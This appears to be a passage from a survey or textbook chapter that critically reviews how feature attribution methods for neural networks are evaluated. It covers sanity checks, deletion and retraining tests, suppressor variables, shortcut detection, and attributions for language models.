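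The kind of data also affects the result. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without its last step, which multiplies by the distance from the baseline. On photographs, leaving out that step nearly halved the similarity between maps made before and after scrambling the network's weights. On film reviews, the maps changed completely with or without the step. A word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the program adds up their scores to get one score for the word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so little of the input's pattern survives.

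Kokhlikyan and colleagues also note that how the random weights are drawn matters. The scheme they used made the scrambled network's output much less smooth, so approximating Integrated Gradients with a fixed number of points became less accurate. Some of the change in a map may therefore be approximation error, which the test would count in the method's favour.

### Noise, and layers that survive

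Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to the scoring. A common measure of the similarity of two maps A and B is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

for each small patch, where C is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the whole expression is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. The plain gradient could therefore score well for being noisy, rather than for being sensitive to what the network has learned.

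Their other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network working. If a pixel has no effect on the lower layers, it still has no effect on the output after the layers above are scrambled, and a faithful map should still give it zero. Strong signals also tend to survive. If a neuron receives activations of 10 and 1 through random weights drawn from the same normal distribution, the weaker activation makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. So regions that strongly excite the trained lower layers will probably still dominate the output. Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers in ResNets, which have skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A map that barely changes in such a case correctly reflects how little the network has changed.

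They conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether scrambling affects a map at all, but shouldn't use it to rank methods that pass. That seems right, but guided backpropagation's worst result still stands, since its maps also stayed the same at the final step, when no trained layer was left. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation fits that step better, because a convolutional network with random weights still responds to outlines.

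Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). In one version, they scrambled the network's layers from the bottom up and averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, to remove the advantage that noise gives a method. The gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap in similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the difference.

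Their other version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins), and asks how much the entropy rises when every weight is random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

One test compares the entropy of the histogram of attribution scores for a trained network with the entropy for a network that has learned nothing, which should produce a map with no structure. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best, and none produced maps with entropy close to that of pure noise. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If a map of four pixels changes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1), the entropy stays the same and the method scores zero, although every pixel's attribution has changed.

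The older test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the layers starting from the top and compares maps by absolute rank correlation, despite objections to both choices. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) scrambles the layers in three different orders and reports correlations between 0.09 and 0.30, which at least shows that its result doesn't depend on the order.

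### Deleting and inserting features

Unlike the scrambling test, deletion tests change the input and leave the model unchanged. They remove the features with the highest scores first and record how fast the model's output falls. If the attribution has found the features that the output depends on, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input, adds the highest-scoring features first, and records how fast the output rises.

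da Silva replaced pixels with the image's average value in 100 steps and computed the average fall:

average of f(x) − f(xk) over all steps k

where xk is the image after k steps. SHAP came first with 0.61, followed by GradCAM++ with 0.57, the averaged LIME with 0.53, a version of LIME that uses square grids with 0.49, and Grad-CAM with 0.44. SHAP also led on insertion, though only by 0.88 to 0.86 over GradCAM++. The reported spread of the individual scores was 0.05 or more, so the lead is small.

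Deletion and insertion can favour different rankings even when we know the function completely. An example is f = max(x1, x2) + 0.3 · x3 at (1, 1, 1), where removing a feature sets it to 0. The table gives the average output over the three steps.

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
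| x3, x1, x2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

On the deletion test, the best ranking puts x1 and x2 first, because the output hardly falls until both are gone. On the insertion test, the best ranking starts with x1 and then x3, because x2 adds nothing once x1 is present. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.3, so SHAP's ranking is the best possible on deletion but only second best on insertion. Both tests use only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

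Critics usually object that these tests rely on unrealistic inputs, so the output may fall because the image looks unnatural rather than because evidence was removed. Binder and colleagues, who use such a test themselves, concede that it produces increasingly implausible images and that its results depend on what replaces the removed parts.

Deletion tests may not compare methods fairly, because methods differ in which pixels they remove. A fine-grained map scatters its highest scores, so deleting those pixels leaves small holes all over the picture, while deleting the top of a coarse map leaves one large hole. da Silva describes SHAP's maps as the finest-grained of the five and Grad-CAM's as the coarsest. SHAP's lead on deletion may therefore partly reflect how much scattered holes disrupt a network's predictions.

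Binder and colleagues tested three networks by blurring the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs instead of painting over them. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the output substantially more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation therefore outperformed methods that had passed the scrambling test, which it had failed.

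These two results are compatible. Most image networks rely on edges and fine texture, which blurring removes and guided backpropagation highlights. A map can therefore highlight pixels that matter to nearly any network while depending very little on the network it is meant to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, in which maps from other networks identified unimportant pixels better than a network's own map, supports this. A high deletion score is therefore little help to someone who wants to know what is peculiar to one network, perhaps because that network makes odd mistakes.

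### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, then train a new classifier on what is left, so that the test images resemble the ones it was trained on. If the new classifier is still accurate, the deleted pixels can't have held much information necessary for the classification. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

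Two other methods, which train a second network to mask out the important parts of an image, have passed a test of faithfulness. When *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) tested them, the accuracy of new classifiers fell steeply as the masks grew.

The new classifier is a different model, which can make the test misleading. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record and the original model uses only x1, so the attribution (1, 0) is faithful to it. If we delete x1 and retrain, the new model learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy, so the attribution fails the test. An attribution of (1/2, 1/2) would pass, because we would delete both features and accuracy would drop sharply. The test measures whether the deleted features held information that the remaining ones lack, which is a property of the data. It therefore gives better scores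 to attributions that are true to the data than to ones that are true to the model.

The shape of the holes can also reveal the image's class. If a map traces the stroke of a handwritten 7 perfectly, deleting those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a 7, which a new classifier can learn to recognize. Accuracy therefore falls less when the map follows the digit more closely.

### Models with a known answer

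Researchers can also set up a test so that they know the correct attribution in advance. One way is to take a model simple enough to read, apply the attribution method as if the model were opaque, and compare the result with what the model computes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this the white box check. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to count how many of a small classifier's features LIME recovered.

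Comparing attributions with a model's readable formula works well for checking which features the model uses, but badly for checking how much each one contributes. As the product function shows, a readable formula doesn't determine each feature's correct share. The test is also limited to small, readable models, while people want attributions for large models they can't read.

The other way is to design the data so that an accurate model has to use a particular feature. In Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, a network that identifies the added shape with 99% accuracy must be using the shape, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted it. The two methods did equally well on these tasks, although the original scrambling test gives them very different results.

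Designers can choose which features determine the label, but they still have to infer how the model reaches its answer. The network for pairs of photographs was right about 77% of the time, so on some pairs it wasn't doing what its designers intended. Even when it was right, it may have used both photographs. The label depends only on the espresso, but the network has to work out which photograph counts, and recognising a baboon is a good clue that the other one does. A map that put some weight on the baboon might therefore be wrong, or it might reflect a strategy that the designers hadn't thought of.

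### When methods disagree

Users rarely run any of these tests. They run two attribution methods on the same prediction and find that the results conflict, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Besides the rank correlation, whose median was below 0.5, they used measures such as the overlap between each method's top few features and whether the signs match. The choice of measure matters because two methods that list the same five features in opposite orders agree completely by overlap but disagree completely by rank.

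da Silva measured the overlap between pairs of maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The values ran from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and square-grid LIME, to 0.71, for GradCAM++ and the averaged LIME. These numbers need a comparison with chance. If two unrelated maps each highlight a fraction p of the image, their expected Dice coefficient is about p, so for maps that cover half the image, 0.52 would be almost no agreement at all.

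The study treats the higher values as a sign that the regions affect the network's decisions, and proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two of three methods agree on. But methods can agree because they share a flaw. In the calculation with black and white pixels, the maps of two unrelated networks had a rank correlation of 0.98 because both maps had copied the input.

The tests also disagree with each other. Ranked by overlap with the pathologists, da Silva's five methods are GradCAM++, averaged LIME, SHAP, square-grid LIME and Grad-CAM, but ranking them by deletion moves SHAP from third place to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.7, even though both come from the same study and images. The study also reports that GradCAM++'s lead over SHAP in overlap was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), which is hard to reconcile with their 95% confidence intervals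 of 0.515 to 0.525 and 0.453 to 0.467. Results disagree more between studies, as they do for guided backpropagation. Heatmaps are common in pathology, yet *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have barely investigated whether they are valid for models of whole tissue slides.

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they deal with conflicting attributions, and many described ad hoc rules, such as going with the method they liked best. The methods mostly measure different quantities, as the gradient and Integrated Gradients do for the product function, so someone who picks a favourite is choosing which quantity to measure without noticing. Preferring one method would be reasonable if they all measured the same quantity and the person had learned which one to trust.

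Two programs that compute Shapley values can disagree because they use different value functions or because one has drawn too few samples. If a user gives both programs the same data, prediction to explain and value function, any remaining disagreement is due to error in at least one of them.

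## Features the model uses and features that carry information

A perfectly faithful attribution shows only which features affect the model's output, not whether those features are associated with the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. A model can ignore a feature that is strongly associated with the target, as the Lasso did when it kept one of several correlated genes. It can also depend on a feature that, by itself, has no association with the target. Readers often assume that the features a model uses are associated with the target. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for age in a disease model may conclude that the disease is more common in older people, but the score alone does not establish this.

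### Suppressors

Suppose a shop sells honey in glass jars of varying thickness, and a model has to predict the weight of the honey, y. It knows the weight of the full jar, x1, and the weight of the same jar when empty, x2. If d is the weight of the glass,

x1 = y + d

x2 = d

The amount of honey doesn't depend on the thickness of the glass, so d is independent of y. The model x1 − x2 always equals y, and it gives x2 a coefficient of −1, although the weight of the empty jar alone carries no information about the amount of honey.

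Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model corrects for age by giving it a weight. In photographs, lighting and weather can be suppressors.

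Most attribution methods give nonzero scores to suppressors, which are features that help a model predict the target but carry no information about it on their own. Suppose a model finds the weight of a jar's contents by subtracting the empty jar's weight from the full jar's. If the full jar weighs 800 grams and the empty jar 300, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the two weights scores of (800, −300). If the average full jar weighs 650 grams and the average empty one 250, the Shapley values under marginal absence are (150, −50). Under conditional absence, the empty jar's weight also gets a nonzero score. If the weights of the contents and the empty jar are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the empty jar's weight contributes 0 when it is added first and 25 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 12.5. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, the plain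 gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) among other methods that score suppressors.

A suppressor's score can be large. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, but this comparison depends on the units. If the shop weighed empty jars in ounces and everything else in grams, the weight of x2 would be about −28. If each feature were measured in its own standard deviations, x2 would always have the smaller weight in this example, because full jars vary more than empty ones.

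### Should a score imply an association?

Haufe and colleagues think that attributions should meet a condition they call the statistical association property:

xj gets a score that differs significantly from zero ⇒ xj and y are statistically dependent

They argue that the usual purposes of attributions require it. A doctor who checks a model's important features against medical knowledge might reject a good model because it corrects for age. A scientist looking for causes of a disease might waste time studying a suppressor. Someone who wants more honey gains nothing by changing the jar. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods by this standard on artificial data and found that many performed poorly.

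An attribution that gives x2 a nonzero score is still right about the model. If someone enters 310 grams for the empty jar instead of 300, the prediction falls by 10 grams, and a person checking the model for errors needs to know that. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object that this doesn't tell people what role a feature plays.

Many methods can't meet the condition even in principle. Suppose another model predicts people's savings from their income, x1, and their spending, x2, assumed independent. Its formula is also x1 − x2, but now x2 is associated with the target, because people who spend more save less. A method that uses only the formula, the input and a fixed baseline must give both models the same attributions, so its attributions can't show whether x2 is a suppressor. Making the model simple enough to read doesn't help,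 since the two formulas are identical.

The association property also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is their product. Knowing either feature alone leaves the target equally likely to be 1 or −1, so a method with the association property must give both zero importance, even though together they determine the target exactly. This is a problem for Haufe and colleagues, because one purpose they discuss is discovering unknown interactions between genes.

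"Carries no information" can mean that a feature is uninformative by itself, or that it is uninformative even when combined with other features. The weight of an empty jar is uninformative by itself, but once we know that the full jar weighs 800 grams, we can use it to calculate exactly how much honey there is. If the weights of the jar and the honey are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear model given only the full jar's weight can explain only half the variance in the honey's weight. Deletion tests therefore reward methods that assign importance to suppressors, which are features like the empty jar's weight that help only in combination with others. Haufe and colleagues count this against the tests, but a test of what the model depends on should give that result.

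One alternative they recommend, the Pattern approach, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the honey model, the output has zero covariance with x2, so x2 gets a score of zero. Newer versions extend the idea to non-linear models. The Pattern approach answers the doctor's question about age, but it would not show the shop that an error in the empty jar's weight spoils the prediction.

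The distinction matters when the feature is a protected attribute. A hiring model might give sex a weight because sex helps predict performance, or because the weight corrects for the effect of sex on another feature, such as a biased test score. An auditor enforcing a rule against any use of sex only needs to know that the weight exists. An auditor checking whether the model disadvantages women also needs to know what the weight does, which an attribution doesn't show.

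### The horse and the watermark

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Unlike a suppressor, it is associated with the target, though the association may not hold when the data change. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons people use attributions, and the standard example of success involves pictures of horses.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were accurate on horses. The deep network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse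 pictures had a source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark, and that nobody had noticed this for years.

"Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed able to count but was really reading the body language of the people around him. The Fisher vector model was similarly right for the wrong reason, which Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that model's horse predictions but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

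They also found a shortcut in the deep network by automatically clustering its maps. For some aeroplane pictures, the network relied on the padding, usually plain blue, that had been added to make the image square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Inspecting maps by eye for all 20 classes had not revealed this shortcut.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These successes don't show how often attributions reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately building shortcuts into models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding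 it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then compared maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation using SSIM, the similarity index described in the previous section. When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for hand X-rays. The methods could confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspected, but none reliably revealed the blurred background.

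The maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For hand X-rays, the similarity of these maps to the ideal map was between 0.46 and 0.61. For dogs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 with models that ignored the tag and 0.71 with models that relied on it. A user who trusted the gradient map would therefore have been more suspicious of the models that ignored the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know about the tag by comparing maps from the two kinds of model on images without it. They conclude that such a user could not detect the problem from the maps. For hand X-rays, though, the maps from every method except guided backpropagation did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they would normally call weak. This difference is of little use to someone who has only one model, and it doesn't show what the shortcut is.

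In an experiment, 200 people rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about shortcuts. Those who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4. The maps may have made people slightly more cautious, but they didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it had been warned and used a different tool, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user names.

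Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these similarity measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a simple artificial test, a perfect explanation scored 1.000 for detecting a known shortcut, but random noise scored 0.965. They instead trained a classifier to predict from a map whether the model relied on a shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% on another. On the second set, it succeeded even with images from an unrelated class without the shortcut, where people could see nothing wrong.

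So the maps contain information about shortcuts that people can't see. But the classifier had learned from the maps of 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without it. Training those models requires knowing about the shortcut, so the method doesn't yet help with one that nobody suspects. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction to particular regions of the training images, and report that this reveals shortcuts that ordinary attributions miss.

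### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Lapuschkin and colleagues' map highlighted a tag that the model relied on, but it might have highlighted the tag anyway, because tags are bright and have sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a pale, translucent watermark to some of the pictures and trained convolutional networks in three settings:

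- **confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark
- **balanced:** half of each had it
- **no watermark:** none of the pictures had it

The table shows the networks' AUROC, in percent, on each kind of test data. AUROC is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
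| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data had clearly learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

Clark and colleagues then explained each test picture twice, with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from gradients), two versions of LRP and deconvolution, the forerunner of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A result of 2 means that pixels in that area got twice the usual score. These are the averages for cat pictures:

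| What produced the map | Without watermark | With watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients, confounded training | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| Integrated Gradients, balanced training | 1.03 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, no-watermark training | 1.17 | 2.44 |
| Edge filter | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| Brightness of the picture | 0.97 | 1.40 |

The edge filter does not use a network, but its numbers are close to those of Integrated Gradients. Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in relative importance, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The highest scores came from networks trained on data without watermarks, so neither shortcuts nor suppression can be the main cause.

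Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the lightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks and showed no clear change for the other networks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

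Another study used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, described by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, the researchers darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 96.8 on similar data but 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class. But whatever the training data, every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones.

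### Does the model matter so little?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect visible properties of the test image, largely independent of the model. The results with inverted colours suggest a narrower explanation for some of the methods. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which here was zero. Zero is normally black, which is far from a pale watermark, but with inverted colours it is white, which is close to the watermark. The same multiplication affects Gradient SHAP and the version of LRP that behaves like gradient times input. It also helps explain the lightness result, since brighter pictures have larger lightness values.

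We can use the table to estimate how much this matters. If the gradients were equally large everywhere, the ratio for Integrated Gradients would rise by about 0.4, as the ratio for brightness does. That is more than half the actual rise for networks trained with watermarks and a third of the rise for those trained without them. The study didn't include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which don't multiply by pixel values.

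A high score for the watermark isn't necessarily wrong when the network was trained without watermarks. Those networks' AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the test pictures had the watermark, so it does affect their output. AUROC fell further, to 84.7, when most of the marked pictures were of dogs, which suggests that the watermark shifted the output towards "cat". Networks trained on balanced data had learned to handle the watermark, and their AUROC barely fell. The watermark also scored lower for these networks, as it should if the explanation method is faithful.

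The comparison between confounded and balanced training is harder to dismiss. The watermark badly misled the networks trained on confounded data and hardly affected those trained on balanced data, but Integrated Gradients gave it similar scores in the two groups, 1.89 and 1.72 respectively. A user could not tell from one such map whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark.

Part of the reason may be that Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. Suppose two watermark pixels contribute +3 each in one network, and +3 and −3 in another. The average absolute score is 3 in both, but the watermark raises the output by 6 in the first network and not at all in the second. By completeness, adding a watermark changes the signed total of Integrated Gradients by as much as it changes the output. That total would therefore reflect how strongly a network responds to the watermark,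 though the change could fall on pixels outside the watermark. The study is strong evidence against the common practice of reading shortcuts from unsigned maps, but it doesn't show that the scores are independent of the model.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one convolutional design in each study, kept the methods' default settings, and didn't measure how much importance the animals received. The watermark could therefore get twice the average score while the dog's face gets three times the average.

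Their results don't overturn the discovery about the horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to two models, and only one model's maps focused on the tag. Brightness and edges alone can't easily explain that difference, although the models were too different for this to be a controlled comparison. The evidence from cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car doesn't depend on any map.

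## The function a model implements and the way it computes it

Two programs can return the same output for every input and still work differently. For example, the parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. One program could store the answers for all eight inputs in a table and look them up. Another could read the bits from left to right and keep a running answer, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the program reads a 1.

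Most attribution methods satisfy implementation invariance, the axiom that models with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, so they can't distinguish the table from the counter. Starting from the baseline (0, 0, 0), switching the bits to 1 one at a time changes the parity to 1, then to 0, then back to 1 at (1, 1, 1). Each bit is equally likely to be switched first, second or third, so its Shapley value is (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3 for both programs. Each bit also gets 1/3 at (1, 1, 1) when the function is the average of the three bits or their product, so these Shapley values don't identify the function either.

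### Which methods obey the axiom

LIME, occlusion and marginal SHAP satisfy implementation invariance, the requirement that models computing the same function get the same explanations, because they use only the model's outputs. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and all path methods satisfy it because they use only the function's gradients. Backpropagation computes these gradients layer by layer, but by the chain rule the result is the same however the network divides up the calculation.

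DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violate the axiom. For features that are never negative, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are the same function. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, the simplest form of DeepLIFT gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first version and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

The original TreeSHAP can also give different attributions to two models that compute the same function. When it treats a feature as unknown, it averages over the branches at each test of that feature, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. Suppose two trees compute x1 · x2, one testing x1 first and the other x2 first, and the features are both 0 in half the training examples and both 1 in the other half. At the input (1, 1), TreeSHAP attributes 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2 for the first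 tree, and 0 to x1 and 1/2 to x2 for the second.

"Every input" can include inputs that nobody uses. Integrated Gradients needs outputs for fractional bits, which networks can compute in different ways. If a network updates its running answer r to r + x − 2rx for each bit x, every bit gets 1/3. If it uses |r − x| instead, x1 and x2 cancel all along the straight line from the baseline, and x3 gets all the credit (taking the slope of |z| at 0 to be 0, as software usually does). Both networks compute parity correctly, but they differ at inputs such as (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the axiom allows their attributions to differ.

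### A defect or a proper limit?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the axiom from the meaning of attribution, which is to assign credit for an output to the inputs, regardless of what happens in between. They add that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can end at different settings that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. The explanation a loan applicant receives shouldn't depend on that starting point.

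But it is useful to know the procedure. Someone who knows whether the program is the table or the counter can predict what will happen when the inputs get longer, because the table covers only three bits and the counter can handle any number. Someone repairing a fault also needs to know where in the procedure it is.

I think the axiom is a reasonable constraint on methods that explain outputs in terms of inputs. It becomes a problem when people present the resulting list as the model's reasoning. Dropping the axiom doesn't solve this, because DeepLIFT's two sets of attributions depend on the layers but nobody could work out the layers from them. We have to look inside the models to tell the counter from the table. Only the counter has a running answer, and flipping it after the second bit changes the final answer.

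### Language models as the hard case

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Each new token is a separate prediction, so a reply of 200 tokens could have 200 attributions. Researchers often reduce the reply to one number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability the model assigns to its original reply after parts of the prompt are masked. This makes the calculation manageable but treats a change of wording like a change of answer.

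The words also interact strongly. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Suppose each of these words alone lowers a sentiment score by 1, while the two together raise it by 1. The word added first gets −1 and the other gets +2, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2. Neither value shows that removing one of the words would turn the praise into criticism.

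In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) trace part of the difficulty to the transformer, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, attention lets each token collect information from others as a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. If a review just repeats the word "perfect", the average is the same for one copy as for ten, whereas an additive model would add the word's score for each copy. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can't be equivalent to an additive model unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

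The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, so Leemann and colleagues tested ordinary transformers that had them. They trained several models on texts generated from ten words, with labels that followed an additive rule. When the input was the word "perfect" repeated, the transformers' outputs hardly changed with the number of repetitions, while simpler networks learned the additive rule fairly well.

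This doesn't rule out additive explanations of single predictions. The theorem concerns equality over all texts, and LIME needs only a good approximation near one text. How good it is has to be measured. Leemann and colleagues compared additive scores with SLALOM, their own surrogate, which gives each token a value v and an importance s:

output = sum of αi · vi, where αi = exp(si) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sn))

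For example, if "perfect" has a value of 3 and a weight exp(s) of 4, and "the" has 1 for both, their outputs alone are 3 and 1, and their output together is (4 · 3 + 1 · 1)/5 = 2.6. Adding "the" to "perfect" lowers the output even though the value of "the" is positive. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor.

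SLALOM's advantage largely disappears if people only want to rank words by importance. In a deletion test on film reviews, where lower scores are better, SHAP and a single-score version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032 over three language models. LRP scored 0.041, LIME 0.094, Integrated Gradients 0.50 and the plain gradient 0.54. An additive explanation can therefore rank words usefully even when its numbers predict the model's output poorly.

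### Relevance propagation through attention

LRP needs new rules for transformers because attention multiplies the weight one token gives another by the information it collects from that token, and both depend on the text. Attention therefore raises the same problem as the product function. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives a total of 2, while LRP has to keep the total at 1. LRP could divide the credit equally, (1/2, 1/2), or treat the attention weight as fixed and credit only the information, (0, 1).

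In practice, the calculation can still take a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies each input by a modified gradient, with special rules at the attention layers and the normalization layers, which rescale activations. The choice of rules matters. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early programs applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of each layer.

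### Searching for combinations of words

Interaction indices become impractical for long texts, because 100 words form about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods handled up to about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter.

SPEX describes the model's output as a sum with one term per group. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are present. In these terms, three-bit parity is

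1/2 − 1/2 · s, where s is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd

A constant and a single group of three bits describe the whole parity function. This description distinguishes parity from the average and the product of the bits, but it is the same for the table and the counter.

SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message sent over a noisy line, and finding the important groups of words resembles decoding that message. For groups of up to five among 100 words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

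*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by a factor of about ten. It masks words at random, fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important groups from the trees. This works well if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it matter too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from one of the most important groups left another of the most important groups more than 80% of the time. Parity is not hierarchical, since the group of three bits matters but none of its pairs or single bits do. Butler and colleagues confirm that the trees do badly on functions with a few such interactions.

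Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than additive scores. In its own tests, SPEX improved on additive scores by up to 20% on long inputs. Both papers measure faithfulness on randomly masked texts, which usually lack about half their words. A good score therefore shows that the method predicts the model's response to heavily masked text. The method's accuracy could be different when only one word is missing.

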